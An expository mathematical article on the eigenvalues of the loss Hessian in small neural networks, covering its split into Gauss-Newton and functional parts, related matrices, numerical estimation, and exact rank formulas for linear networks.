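# The eigenvalues of the loss Hessian in small neural networks, and how to predict them

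## The three matrices and how to read their eigenvalues

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network fits its examples. The gradient, made of the loss's first derivatives with respect to the parameters, gives the slope of the loss at the current parameters. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the curvature, which is how fast that slope changes as the parameters move. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η diverges along any eigenvector of the Hessian whose eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Methods for pruning networks or estimating their uncertainty also use the Hessian or an approximation to it.

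The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so it is too big to write out for a large network but can be computed in full for a small one. Sagun, Evci and colleagues did this for networks of a few thousand parameters in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, and found the matrix "not slightly singular but extremely so". Almost all the eigenvalues were at or near zero, and a few were much larger than the rest. There are partly exact answers to how many eigenvalues differ from zero, how large they are, and why a few are so much larger. To reach them, we first split the Hessian into two matrices that behave quite differently.

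### A small network and its curvature

A fully connected network has L weight matrices W₁, …, W_L. It multiplies an input x, a list of d numbers, by W₁, applies an activation function to each number in the result, multiplies by W₂, and so on. The activation function is either ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or the S-shaped tanh. The last matrix produces K outputs, written F(x). The vector θ contains all the entries of all the weight matrices, and its length p is the number of parameters.

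A useful example is a network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, and 10 outputs. Without bias terms, it has 64·30 + 30·20 + 20·10 = 2,720 parameters. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) used a similar setup in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, shrinking images to 64 pixels so that they could compute the whole Hessian exactly.

Given N training samples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the training loss is the average

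ℒ(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For squared error, ℓ is ½|F(x) − y|². For cross entropy, the usual loss in classification, a softmax turns the K outputs into probabilities π₁, …, π_K by exponentiating each output and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss ℓ is then −log of the probability of the correct class.

Conventions differ for the factor in front of the sum. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) keeps this factor separate from the loss of one sample, because software mixes the two. For example, PyTorch's averaged squared error divides by the number of outputs as well as by N, and has no ½. With ten outputs, every eigenvalue is therefore one fifth of its value under the formula above. The number of non-zero eigenvalues stays the same, but comparing predicted sizes with measured ones requires using the same factor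 for both.

Write H_L for the Hessian of ℒ. (The subscript stands for "loss"; L on its own is the number of weight matrices.) If the parameters move a distance t along a unit vector v, then to second order

ℒ(θ + tv) ≈ ℒ(θ) + t·gᵀv + ½t²·vᵀH_L v,

where g is the gradient. The number vᵀH_L v is the curvature of the loss along v. Since H_L is symmetric, it has p real eigenvalues with mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and when v is one of these eigenvectors the curvature along v is exactly the eigenvalue. Along any other direction the curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with the squared components of v as the weights. So the largest eigenvalue is the sharpest upward bend available anywhere, and a negative eigenvalue belongs to a direction in which the loss bends downward. A zero eigenvalue means that the loss has no curvature along its eigenvector. The loss can still slope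 in that direction, or bend at third or higher order.

### Where the two parts come from

The parameters affect the loss only through the outputs F, so the chain rule applies. For one sample, the derivative of the loss with respect to parameter θ_a is

∂ℓ/∂θ_a = Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂F_c)(∂F_c/∂θ_a).

Each term is a product of two factors, and both factors depend on the parameters. Differentiating again, now with respect to θ_b, therefore gives two groups of terms:

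∂²ℓ/∂θ_a∂θ_b = Σ_c Σ_e (∂F_c/∂θ_a)(∂²ℓ/∂F_c∂F_e)(∂F_e/∂θ_b) + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂F_c)(∂²F_c/∂θ_a∂θ_b).

To write this with matrices, let J be the K × p matrix of first derivatives of the outputs (the Jacobian), let B be the K × K matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and let δ be the residual, the vector of first derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. For squared error δ is prediction minus target. Averaging over the samples then gives

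H_L = H_o + H_f,

H_o = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ,

H_f = (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_c δᵢ_c ∇²F_c(xᵢ).

The first part, H_o, uses only first derivatives of the network. The second, H_f, uses its second derivatives, multiplied by the residual. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann named the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian. The split is much older than these names, and most of the literature calls H_o the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. Sagun and colleagues use different notation, writing G for H_o and plain H for H_f.

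H_o never has a negative eigenvalue under either of the two losses. To see why, move the parameters a little along v. To first order the outputs on sample i change in proportion to uᵢ = Jᵢv, and

vᵀH_o v = (1/N) Σᵢ uᵢᵀBᵢuᵢ.

Everything now depends on B. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues (2026), in *Error whitening*, give it for both cases. For squared error B is the identity, so each term is the squared length of uᵢ, which cannot be negative. For cross entropy B is diag(π) − ππᵀ, and multiplying out gives

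uᵀBu = Σ_c π_c u_c² − (Σ_c π_c u_c)².

This is the variance of a random quantity that takes the value u_c with probability π_c, so it is also nonnegative. The same argument works for any loss that is convex in the outputs, even though the loss is usually far from convex in the parameters.

The calculation also gives a meaning to the zero eigenvalues of H_o. For squared error, vᵀH_o v is zero exactly when every uᵢ is zero. These are the directions in parameter space that leave the network's outputs unchanged, to first order, on every training sample. (For cross entropy the outputs may also all shift by the same amount, since the softmax ignores such a shift.)

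H_f can have eigenvalues of either sign, because residuals can be positive or negative. If every residual switched sign, H_f would become −H_f and all its eigenvalues would switch sign too. In a linear network (one with no activation functions), the output is a linear function of each weight matrix when the others are held fixed, so its second derivatives within a layer are zero. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann call H_f "block-hollow" because only blocks that pair two different layers can be non-zero. The diagonal of H_f is therefore all zeros. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so those of H_f sum to zero, and unless H_f is itself zero, it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The same is true of a ReLU network wherever it is differentiable. With tanh, the diagonal blocks are no longer zero and this argument fails, but the eigenvalues still don't have to share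 one sign.

Any negative curvature in the loss therefore comes from H_f. If vᵀH_L v is negative and vᵀH_o v is not, then vᵀH_f v must be negative.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this has one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no activation function, so f = w₂·w₁·x. The loss is squared error on a single training sample with x = 1 and y = 1. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2 and the residual is δ = 2 − 1 = 1.

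The first derivatives of f are w₂x = 2 with respect to w₁ and w₁x = 1 with respect to w₂. The outer product of the vector (2, 1) with itself is

H_o = [4 2; 2 1],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 5, along (2, 1), and 0, along (1, −2).

For the second derivatives, f is linear in each weight taken alone, so the only one that survives is the mixed one, which equals x = 1. Multiplying by the residual gives

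H_f = [0 1; 1 0],

with eigenvalue +1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1). The sum is

H_L = [4 3; 3 1],

whose eigenvalues are (5 ± √45)/2, or about 5.85 and −0.85.

The eigenvalues of H_L can't be found by adding those of H_o and H_f, because the two matrices have different eigenvectors. Adding largest to largest and smallest to smallest would give 6 and −1, but the eigenvalues of H_L are 5.85 and −0.85. Only the totals have to agree (5.85 − 0.85 = 5 + 0 + 1 − 1). The difference in eigenvectors is a large part of why the eigenvalues of H_L are harder to predict than those of H_o or H_f alone.

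Moving along the zero direction of H_o changes w₁ to 1 + t and w₂ to 2 − 2t. Their product is 2 − 2t², so the output does not change to first order, which is why the eigenvalue is zero. To second order the output falls, and because it was too high, the loss falls too. The loss along this line is ½(1 − 2t²)², whose second derivative at t = 0 is −4. Dividing by 5, the squared length of (1, −2), gives a curvature of −0.8, all of which comes from H_f.

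If the target is instead y = 3, the output is too low, the residual is −1, and H_f becomes [0 −1; −1 0]. Its eigenvalues are still +1 and −1, but H_L is now [4 1; 1 1], with eigenvalues of about 4.30 and 0.70, so the loss has no negative curvature. Moving along (1, −2) still lowers the output, but this now increases the error. The eigenvalues of H_f alone therefore don't determine how many negative eigenvalues H_L has. How the eigenvectors of H_f line up with those of H_o also matters.

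With y = 2 the network fits its one sample perfectly, so the residual is zero and H_L equals H_o. In general, H_f is zero whenever the residuals on all samples are zero.

### Relatives of the outer-product Hessian

Several other matrices in the literature have the same or nearly the same non-zero eigenvalues as H_o. Papers use them interchangeably, which is harmless in some cases but causes problems in one.

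The Fisher matrix is defined by treating the network as a probability model. Under cross entropy, the network assigns probabilities to the classes. Under squared error, F(x) can be treated as the mean of a Gaussian with variance one. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself, taken over training inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own distribution instead of the true labels. Since the gradient is Jᵀδ, the average for one input is Jᵀ E[δδᵀ] J, where E[δδᵀ] is the identity in the Gaussian case and diag(π) − ππᵀ in the softmax case. These are the same matrices B as before, so the Fisher matrix equals H_o for both losses, given matching scaling. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) also notes this equality.

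Using the true labels instead of the drawn ones gives a different matrix, which Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the "empirical Fisher" and identify as the uncentred covariance of the loss gradients. For one sample it is JᵀδδᵀJ, where δ is the actual residual. In the two-weight example with y = 1, it equals H_o because δ² = 1. Moving the target to y = 1.9 reduces the residual to 0.1 and the empirical Fisher's eigenvalue from 5 to 0.05, while H_o's eigenvalue stays at 5. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) makes the general point that as the residuals go to zero, the empirical Fisher also goes to zero, while the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices approach the Hessian.

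The phrase "covariance of the gradients" is used for two different matrices. Sagun and colleagues use it for the gradients of the model's outputs, which gives H_o. Elsewhere it refers to the gradients of the loss, which gives the empirical Fisher. Some papers also subtract the mean gradient first, which gives the zero matrix when there is only one sample.

The last of the three matrices is the tangent kernel matrix. Stacking the Jacobians of all the samples gives a KN × p matrix J. For squared error, H_o is the p × p matrix JᵀJ/N. The tangent kernel matrix is the KN × KN matrix JJᵀ/N, whose entries are inner products between the output gradients of pairs of samples. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues. If JᵀJv = λv with λ not zero, then multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = λ(Jv). Jv is not zero because JᵀJv is not zero, so Jv is an eigenvector of JJᵀ with the same eigenvalue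 λ. Only the number of zero eigenvalues differs, because the matrices differ in size. In the two-weight example, the kernel matrix is the single number 2² + 1² = 5, so it has no zero eigenvalue. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) uses JJᵀ throughout because it has a simpler form for linear networks. Under cross entropy, the plain JJᵀ no longer gives the right eigenvalues, and J must first be multiplied on the output side by the square root of B.

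These are the eigenvalues for the two-weight network with three different targets:

| Matrix | y = 1 (δ = 1) | y = 1.9 (δ = 0.1) | y = 3 (δ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_o and the Fisher matrix | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| H_f | 1 and −1 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 1 and −1 |
| H_L | 5.85 and −0.85 | 5.08 and −0.08 | 4.30 and 0.70 |
| Empirical Fisher | 5 and 0 | 0.05 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Tangent kernel matrix | 5 | 5 | 5 |

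### Three different splits called "bulk and outliers"

Nearly every paper on this subject says the spectrum consists of a bulk and some outliers. But the phrase covers at least three ways of dividing the eigenvalues, which can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred.

One way is to separate the zero eigenvalues from the non-zero ones. The number of non-zero eigenvalues is the rank, which can be calculated exactly for linear networks. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann use this split when they predict the size of the bulk around zero from rank formulas. The bulk here contains only the zero eigenvalues and excludes even very small non-zero ones.

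A second way is to separate a few large eigenvalues from the rest. The bulk then includes the zeros and many small non-zero eigenvalues, and an outlier is an eigenvalue with a clear gap below it. Sagun and colleagues mostly use the terms this way. No theorem determines where the gap is, so it has to be judged, and they tried three rules for doing so: the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, the largest ratio between neighbours, and the "elbow" in a plot of the sorted eigenvalues. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) uses a variant for H_o in deep linear networks. It sets the zeros aside and finds that the non-zero eigenvalues form two separate clusters, so the gap lies among eigenvalues that the rank split groups together.

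The third way comes from random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. As such a matrix grows, most of its eigenvalues fill an interval with a smooth density, and the theory can predict which ones stay isolated outside it. Sagun and colleagues quote a theorem of this kind for matrices built like H_o, assuming that the data entries are independent and that the numbers of parameters and samples grow in a fixed proportion. The theorem puts the exact zeros in a separate group. The bulk is the continuous part, which follows a known curve (the Marchenko–Pastur law). The outliers are the isolated eigenvalues on either side of the bulk, so an outlier in this sense can be small, lying between zero and the bulk's left edge. The paper's introduction uses "bulk" differently, for a group made up mostly of zeros.

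A finite list of eigenvalues has no continuous density, so the third split describes a limit. Arjevani raises this point against random-matrix explanations. The familiar pattern of many eigenvalues near zero and a few set apart already appears in very small networks, where a limit theorem does not by itself explain it. One of Arjevani's examples is a three-layer ReLU network with 2 × 2 weight matrices and 18 parameters, including biases, so its Hessian has only 18 eigenvalues.

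The first two splits can give very different counts in the network with 2,720 parameters. A linear network of this shape has 1,440 non-zero eigenvalues and 1,280 zeros, according to a rank formula that Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann checked against exact computations. These counts hold if the inputs vary in all 64 dimensions and training has not yet removed the residuals. The nearest measurement for the second split is from Sagun and colleagues, who used three rules to count the large eigenvalues of a trained ReLU network with ten classes and 4,270 parameters, and got 11, 12 and 10. If the smaller network behaves similarly, it has about ten large eigenvalues.

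| | "Bulk" | "Outliers" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero against non-zero | 1,280 | 1,440 |
| A few large ones against the rest | about 2,710 | about 10 |

Roughly 1,430 eigenvalues fall into different groups under the two counts. The comparison is a little unfair, since the count of 1,440 is from the start of training and the count of ten is from the end. But even when the network fits the data perfectly, the first count only falls to 640, the number of non-zero eigenvalues of H_o, which is still about sixty times the second count.

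Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature arises because papers use different splits. The claim that the number of outliers equals the number of classes is roughly right for some trained classifiers under the second split, but badly wrong under the first. A formula for the rank can be exact without showing which of the 1,440 eigenvalues are large enough to affect training.

### Exact computation and its limits

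For small networks, one can compute the full Hessian and all its eigenvalues. With 2,720 parameters, the matrix has about 7.4 million entries, which take up 59 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian by any fixed vector v without forming the matrix, by differentiating gᵀv, where g is the gradient of the loss. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues cite measurements in which one such product takes two to four times as long as a gradient. Multiplying by each of the 2,720 coordinate directions gives the matrix column by column, and a standard library routine can then compute its eigenvalues on an ordinary computer.

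The memory needed to store the Hessian grows with the square of the number of parameters, though. The largest network for which Sagun and colleagues computed exact eigenvalues has 55,660 parameters, and its Hessian would fill about 25 gigabytes in the same format. The Hessian of a network with a million parameters would fill 8 terabytes. The computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows even faster, with the cube of the number of parameters.

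Numerical precision limits how small an eigenvalue can be and still be distinguished from zero. Because computers round numbers, even a good eigenvalue routine makes errors of about the rounding unit times the largest eigenvalue. In 32-bit arithmetic, the default for neural networks, the rounding unit is about 10⁻⁷. If the largest eigenvalue is 10, a true zero may be computed as something like 10⁻⁶, so a true eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ can't be distinguished from zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error falls to about 10⁻¹⁵. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann used 64-bit numbers because they wanted to count zero eigenvalues without including small nonzero ones.

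Even then, counting the nonzero eigenvalues requires a threshold. In linear networks the choice is easy, because the eigenvalues drop abruptly from ordinary sizes to the rounding floor. In networks with tanh activations, the same researchers found many eigenvalues well above that floor but far too small to matter for most purposes. For such networks they report the numerical rank, the number of eigenvalues above a chosen small threshold.

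With ReLU, the Hessian computed on a sample need not converge to the Hessian of the expected loss over the data distribution, however many samples one adds, and higher numerical precision does not help. ReLU has a kink at zero, and automatic differentiation assigns the kink no curvature. Arjevani gives the example of ReLU(x − w), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. For every x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero except at the kink, so averaging over any number of samples gives zero. Yet the average over the whole distribution is a smooth function of w whose second derivative at w = 0 is about 0.40, because the kinks of the individual samples add up to curvature. For the loss on a fixed training set, the computed Hessian is still correct away from the kinks.

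### What iterative estimates leave out

Larger networks need iterative methods, and almost everyone uses some form of the Lanczos algorithm. It starts from a random unit vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, removes the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, rescales the remainder to length one, and repeats. After m steps, it has condensed the Hessian into a small m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on and next to the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this small matrix are called Ritz values, and each has a weight. The Ritz values converge first to the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, so the method suits the second split well.

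Lanczos is poorly suited to counting the zero eigenvalues. In exact arithmetic, a run from one starting vector produces each distinct eigenvalue only once, however many times the Hessian repeats it. The 1,280 zeros of the example network would therefore appear as a single Ritz value at zero, and their number could be estimated only from that value's weight, which is on average 1,280/2,720, or about 0.47. For a uniformly random starting vector, the weight has a standard deviation of about 0.014, which corresponds to an error of about 37 eigenvalues in the count. Averaging over many starts would reduce the error but still give only an estimate, whereas the exact method counts the zeros directly.

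In practice, small non-zero eigenvalues are also hard to distinguish from zeros. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps of the algorithm resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest one divided by m². Meterez and colleagues ran 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million parameters, which let them resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. In their tests on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues, the estimates were very accurate even deep in the tail. The method therefore estimates the shape of a spectrum well, but it doesn't count exact zeros. The error bands were also wider for H_L than for H_o, which they attribute to the negative eigenvalues, because the algorithm has to resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the region around zero.

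Rounding errors also make the successive vectors drift from perpendicular unless a computation-heavy correction is applied, and the algorithm then finds some eigenvalues more than once. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) saw several of these "ghost" copies after only 25 steps on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) describes the same duplicates. Ghosts tend to gather at the top of the spectrum, so someone who counts outliers by counting Ritz values may count the same outlier twice.

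Researchers have partly worked around the trouble near zero. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) estimates, instead of individual eigenvalues, a smoothed density in which zero and very small eigenvalues are indistinguishable. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) reports the weight of the Ritz value closest to zero as the fraction of zero eigenvalues. With many steps, that weight can split between two neighbouring Ritz values, so the paper adds the weights of the two nearest zero. *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network* (2023) groups zero and vanishingly small eigenvalues together, which is reasonable because the difference doesn't affect pruning.

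Granziol reports ten-step runs on a model with 70 billion parameters in which the large peak near zero sat at about 0.01 in one case and about 10⁻⁶ in another. Of the second, Granziol asks, "Is this zero or not?" There is no good way to tell in 32-bit arithmetic at that scale. For a network with 2,720 parameters, one can compute all the eigenvalues in 64-bit precision and check.

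## How many non-zero eigenvalues the outer-product Hessian has

The simplest limit on the number of non-zero eigenvalues of H_o comes from counting samples. Each sample adds one term JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ to the sum, and because Jᵢ has only K rows, that term has rank at most K. The rank of a sum is never larger than the sum of the ranks, so

rank(H_o) ≤ NK.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, use this bound for a fixed dataset and hidden layers whose width grows without limit, where it is informative. With two or more hidden layers, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width while NK stays fixed, so almost all the eigenvalues must be zero. For a small network with an ordinary amount of data, the bound is useless because NK is at least as large as the number of parameters. The 64–30–20–10 network from the previous section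 has 2,720 parameters, and NK reaches that number at 272 samples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, NK is 600,000.

A much better count uses how the layers fit together. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derived it for linear networks under squared error, where it is exact.

### One matrix between the weights and the outputs

A linear network computes F(x) = Px, where P = W_L⋯W₁ is the product of all the weight matrices and has K rows and d columns. Suppose each W_l changes by a small amount ΔW_l. To first order the product changes by

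ΔP = Σ_l W_L⋯W_{l+1} ΔW_l W_{l−1}⋯W₁,

and the output on any sample x changes by ΔP·x. In the example network, 2,720 separate weight changes therefore reach the outputs only through the 640 entries of ΔP. Any direction with ΔP = 0 leaves every output unchanged to first order and so has zero curvature under H_o. At least 2,720 − 640 = 2,080 eigenvalues are zero, however many samples there are.

To turn this into an exact count, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann write H_o with the Kronecker product ⊗. For two matrices A and B, A⊗B replaces each entry of A by that entry times the whole of B. If A is the 2 × 2 matrix [a b; c d], then

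A⊗B = [aB bB; cB dB].

When A is the 2 × 2 identity I₂, A⊗B is [B 0; 0 B], two copies of B along the diagonal. B⊗I₂ has the same entries but interleaves the two copies. The rank of A⊗B is the rank of A times the rank of B.

The Kronecker product is useful here because of one identity. Let vec(X) be the entries of a matrix X written out row by row as a single list. Then vec(AXB) = (A⊗Bᵀ)vec(X). Every term of ΔP has the form AXB, with X = ΔW_l, so one large matrix can carry out the whole step from weight changes to ΔP:

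A_oᵀ = [W_L⋯W₂ ⊗ I_d, …, W_L⋯W_{l+1} ⊗ (W_{l−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ, …, I_K ⊗ (W_{L−1}⋯W₁)ᵀ].

The matrix A_oᵀ has Kd rows and p columns, with one block of columns for each layer. If v is the list of all weight changes, then A_oᵀv = vec(ΔP).

The data come in through Σ_xx = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, the covariance of the inputs without subtraction of the mean. The curvature along v is the average of |ΔP·xᵢ|² over the samples. Each of the K rows of ΔP contributes a term of the form (row)Σ_xx(row)ᵀ, so the curvature needs K copies of Σ_xx, one per output. This gives the factorization

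H_o = A_o (I_K ⊗ Σ_xx) A_oᵀ.

In the two-weight network of the previous section, A_oᵀ is the row (w₂, w₁) = (2, 1) and Σ_xx = 1, so the product is again [4 2; 2 1].

This expression does not contain the labels. The middle factor has rank Kr, where r is the rank of Σ_xx, so rank(H_o) ≤ Kr. When r is smaller than d, some combinations of the inputs are zero on every sample. A rotation of the input coordinates can make these combinations separate coordinates, and dropping them leaves W₁ with r columns. The dropped weights contribute only zero eigenvalues. Σ_xx is now invertible, so the curvature along v is zero only if ΔP is zero. The rank of H_o therefore equals the rank of A_o, which is the number of independent changes ΔP that the weights can produce.

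### The rank of two stacked matrices

For a network with two weight matrices,

A_o = [W₂ᵀ ⊗ I_r; I_K ⊗ W₁],

one block on top of the other, with an identity matrix on the right in the first block and on the left in the second. Neither block's rank is hard to find, but the rows of the two blocks overlap. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann handle the overlap with a lemma that they take from Chuai and Tian. If C has n columns and D has m columns, then

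rank [I_m ⊗ C; D ⊗ I_n] = m·rank(C) + n·rank(D) − rank(C)·rank(D).

The published proof uses generalized inverses, but it is quicker to find the dimension of the stacked matrix's null space. Each vector in that null space can be written as an m × n matrix X. By the identity for vec, the upper block maps X to XCᵀ and the lower block maps it to DX. Both are zero exactly when every row of X lies in the null space of C, which has dimension n − rank(C), and every column lies in the null space of D, which has dimension m − rank(D). The matrices that satisfy both conditions form a space of dimension (n − rank(C))(m − rank(D)). Subtracting this from mn, the number of columns in the stacked matrix, gives the formula for its rank.

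A network with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs is small enough to check by hand. Take W₁ = [1 1] and W₂ = [1; −1]. Here C is W₁ and D is W₂ᵀ = [1 −1], and the stacked matrix is

[1 1 0 0; 0 0 1 1; 1 0 −1 0; 0 1 0 −1].

The first row minus the second equals the third plus the fourth, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3. The lemma gives the same rank, 2·1 + 2·1 − 1·1 = 3. One of the four eigenvalues of H_o is zero, and moving along its eigenvector enlarges W₁ by some fraction while shrinking W₂ by the same fraction.

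Deeper networks reduce to this case. Let q be the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths, and suppose first that a hidden layer is the narrowest point. Cutting the product there gives P = UV, where U has q columns and V has q rows. A change to any weight matrix below the cut changes only V, and a change above it changes only U, so

ΔP = U·ΔV + ΔU·V.

These are the changes that a two-layer network with weights V and U can make. If the weights have full rank, none of them is out of reach, since W₁ alone can produce every matrix of the form U·ΔV and W_L alone can produce every matrix of the form ΔU·V. U and V both have rank q, so the lemma gives Kq + rq − q², or

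rank(H_o) = q(r + K − q).

If instead K is the smallest number, W_L⋯W₂ has rank K and changes to W₁ can produce any K × r matrix. The rank is then Kr, which matches the formula for q = K. The same argument works when r is smallest, with W_L in place of W₁. The published proof reaches the same result by eliminating the blocks of A_o one layer at a time.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto give a count that is too low for some networks. For two-layer linear networks they allow at most min(d, M₁)·min(M₁, K) non-zero eigenvalues, where M₁ is the hidden width. If the inputs vary in every dimension, this is right when the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the inputs and the outputs, and too low otherwise. Their count for the 2–1–2 network is 1, but the matrix above has rank 3. Their formula for the sizes of the eigenvalues adds a squared singular value of one layer to a squared singular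 value of the other, and their count omits the sums in which only one of the two is zero. For deeper networks they allow at most the square of the smallest width. If the inputs vary in every dimension, this is too low unless d and K both equal that width.

### 640 out of 2,720

In the example network the inputs vary in all 64 dimensions, so r = 64, and q = min(64, 30, 20, 10) = 10. The formula gives

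10·(64 + 10 − 10) = 640

non-zero eigenvalues out of 2,720, a little under a quarter. The other 2,080 are zero, so the lower limit found above is exact. If one pixel is black in every image, r falls to 63 and the count to 630.

The number of non-zero eigenvalues stays at 640 as long as both hidden layers have at least 10 neurons. Doubling the hidden layers to 60 and 40 neurons raises the number of parameters to 6,640 but still gives 640 non-zero eigenvalues, so each added parameter adds one eigenvalue to the bulk at zero.

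It is also possible to count the zeros directly, as Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, do. In a linear network one can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix G and multiply W₂ by G⁻¹ on the other side. The two cancel and the outputs stay the same. With M₁ hidden neurons, G has M₁² entries, and each one gives an independent direction along which the function does not change. When the layers get narrower from input to output there are further zeros, because W₂ maps some changes of W₁ to zero. For a two-layer network with d > M₁ > K, Kühn and Rosenow find

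M₁² + (d − M₁)(M₁ − K)

zeros and dK non-zero eigenvalues. A 64–20–10 network has 1,480 parameters, and the expression gives 400 + 440 = 840 zeros, which leaves 640. The same accounting works for the three-layer example. Its two hidden layers allow 30² + 20² = 1,300 independent cancelling changes, and the remaining 780 zeros come from changes to W₁ or W₂ that later layers map to zero.

Kühn and Rosenow also computed the spectrum of a linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, and found 60 non-zero eigenvalues, as q(r + K − q) predicts. They point out that these symmetries give zero eigenvalues of H_o for any weights. The symmetries guarantee zero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian only where the gradient is zero. Swapping two hidden neurons also leaves the function unchanged, but it produces no zero eigenvalue because it does not change the weights continuously.

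Biases change the count only slightly. A linear network with biases computes Px + b for some vector b of K numbers, and changing the last layer's bias can give b any value. For inputs with zero mean, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann prove that the rank is at most q(r + K − q) + K, and the rank equalled this bound in all their experiments. With biases, the example network has 2,780 parameters and, by this formula, 650 non-zero eigenvalues. Kühn and Rosenow also find K extra non-zero eigenvalues. Under cross entropy, K becomes K − 1 because adding the same number to every output doesn't change the softmax.

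### Networks with a bottleneck

Now narrow the second hidden layer from 20 neurons to 5. The 64–30–5–10 network has 2,120 parameters, q is 5, and the count is

5·(64 + 10 − 5) = 345.

The bound Kr would still allow 640 non-zero eigenvalues. This is too high because such a network cannot compute every linear function. Its input must pass through a layer of five neurons, so P always has rank 5 or less.

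The number 345 is the dimension of the set of 10 × 64 matrices with rank 5, meaning the number of independent ways to move within that set. Specifying five linearly independent rows of such a matrix takes 5·64 = 320 numbers. Each of the other five rows is a linear combination of these, with five coefficients, which adds 5·5 = 25 numbers. For K × r matrices of rank q, the same count gives qr + (K − q)q = q(r + K − q).

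Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, treat a linear network as a map from weights to matrices P. The matrices it can reach form a determinantal variety, a set defined by setting certain determinants to zero. In the 2–1–2 network the only such equation is P₁₁P₂₂ − P₁₂P₂₁ = 0. It leaves three of the four entries free, and H_o has three non-zero eigenvalues. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same set as its introductory example of the geometry of a network's functions.

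On this reading, the rank of H_o counts the independent ways the network's function can change from where it is now. Widening a hidden layer beyond the bottleneck size does not increase the rank, because it gives more ways of writing the same P but no new P. The same reasoning limits the rank for convolutional networks without activation functions. Each of their layers is a weight matrix with many entries tied together, so a fully connected network of the same widths can produce every ΔP that they can. *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same expression as an upper bound, capped at the number of parameters.

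### When the weights have full rank

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann assume that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows. Taken literally, this is not quite enough, because the proof also needs products of neighbouring matrices to have full rank. Consider a network with widths 1–2–1–2–1 and weights W₁ = [1; 0], W₂ = [0 1], W₃ = [1; 0] and W₄ = [0 1]. All four matrices have full rank, but W₂W₁ and W₄W₃ are both zero. Changing any single matrix leaves one of these products at zero, so the output stays at zero to first order. H_o is therefore the zero matrix, although the formula would give one non-zero eigenvalue.

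Random initialization ensures both. If the entries are independent draws from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the rank falls short only if a column lies exactly in the span of the columns before it, which has probability zero. The same reasoning applies to products. The ranks could in principle fall during training, but Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann prove that they do not fall in any finite time under gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. Their proof covers only square weight matrices and assumes conditions on the data and the starting weights. In their experiments, the ranks also held for non-square matrices.

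For weights that do not meet the assumption, Trager and colleagues give the exact rank. Write W_{>l} for the product of all matrices above layer l and W_{<l} for the product of all those below it, with an identity matrix where there are none. When r = d, their result for the derivative of P with respect to the weights becomes

rank(H_o) = Σ_{l=1}^{L} rank(W_{>l})·rank(W_{<l}) − Σ_{l=1}^{L−1} rank(W_{>l})·rank(W_{<l+1}).

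The number of non-zero eigenvalues depends on which matrix starts at zero. If W₃, the last matrix of the 64–30–20–10 network, starts at zero, only changes to its 200 weights affect the outputs to first order, so the count is 200 instead of 640. If W₁ starts at zero and the other two matrices are random, the count is still 640, because changes to W₁ alone can move P in every direction.

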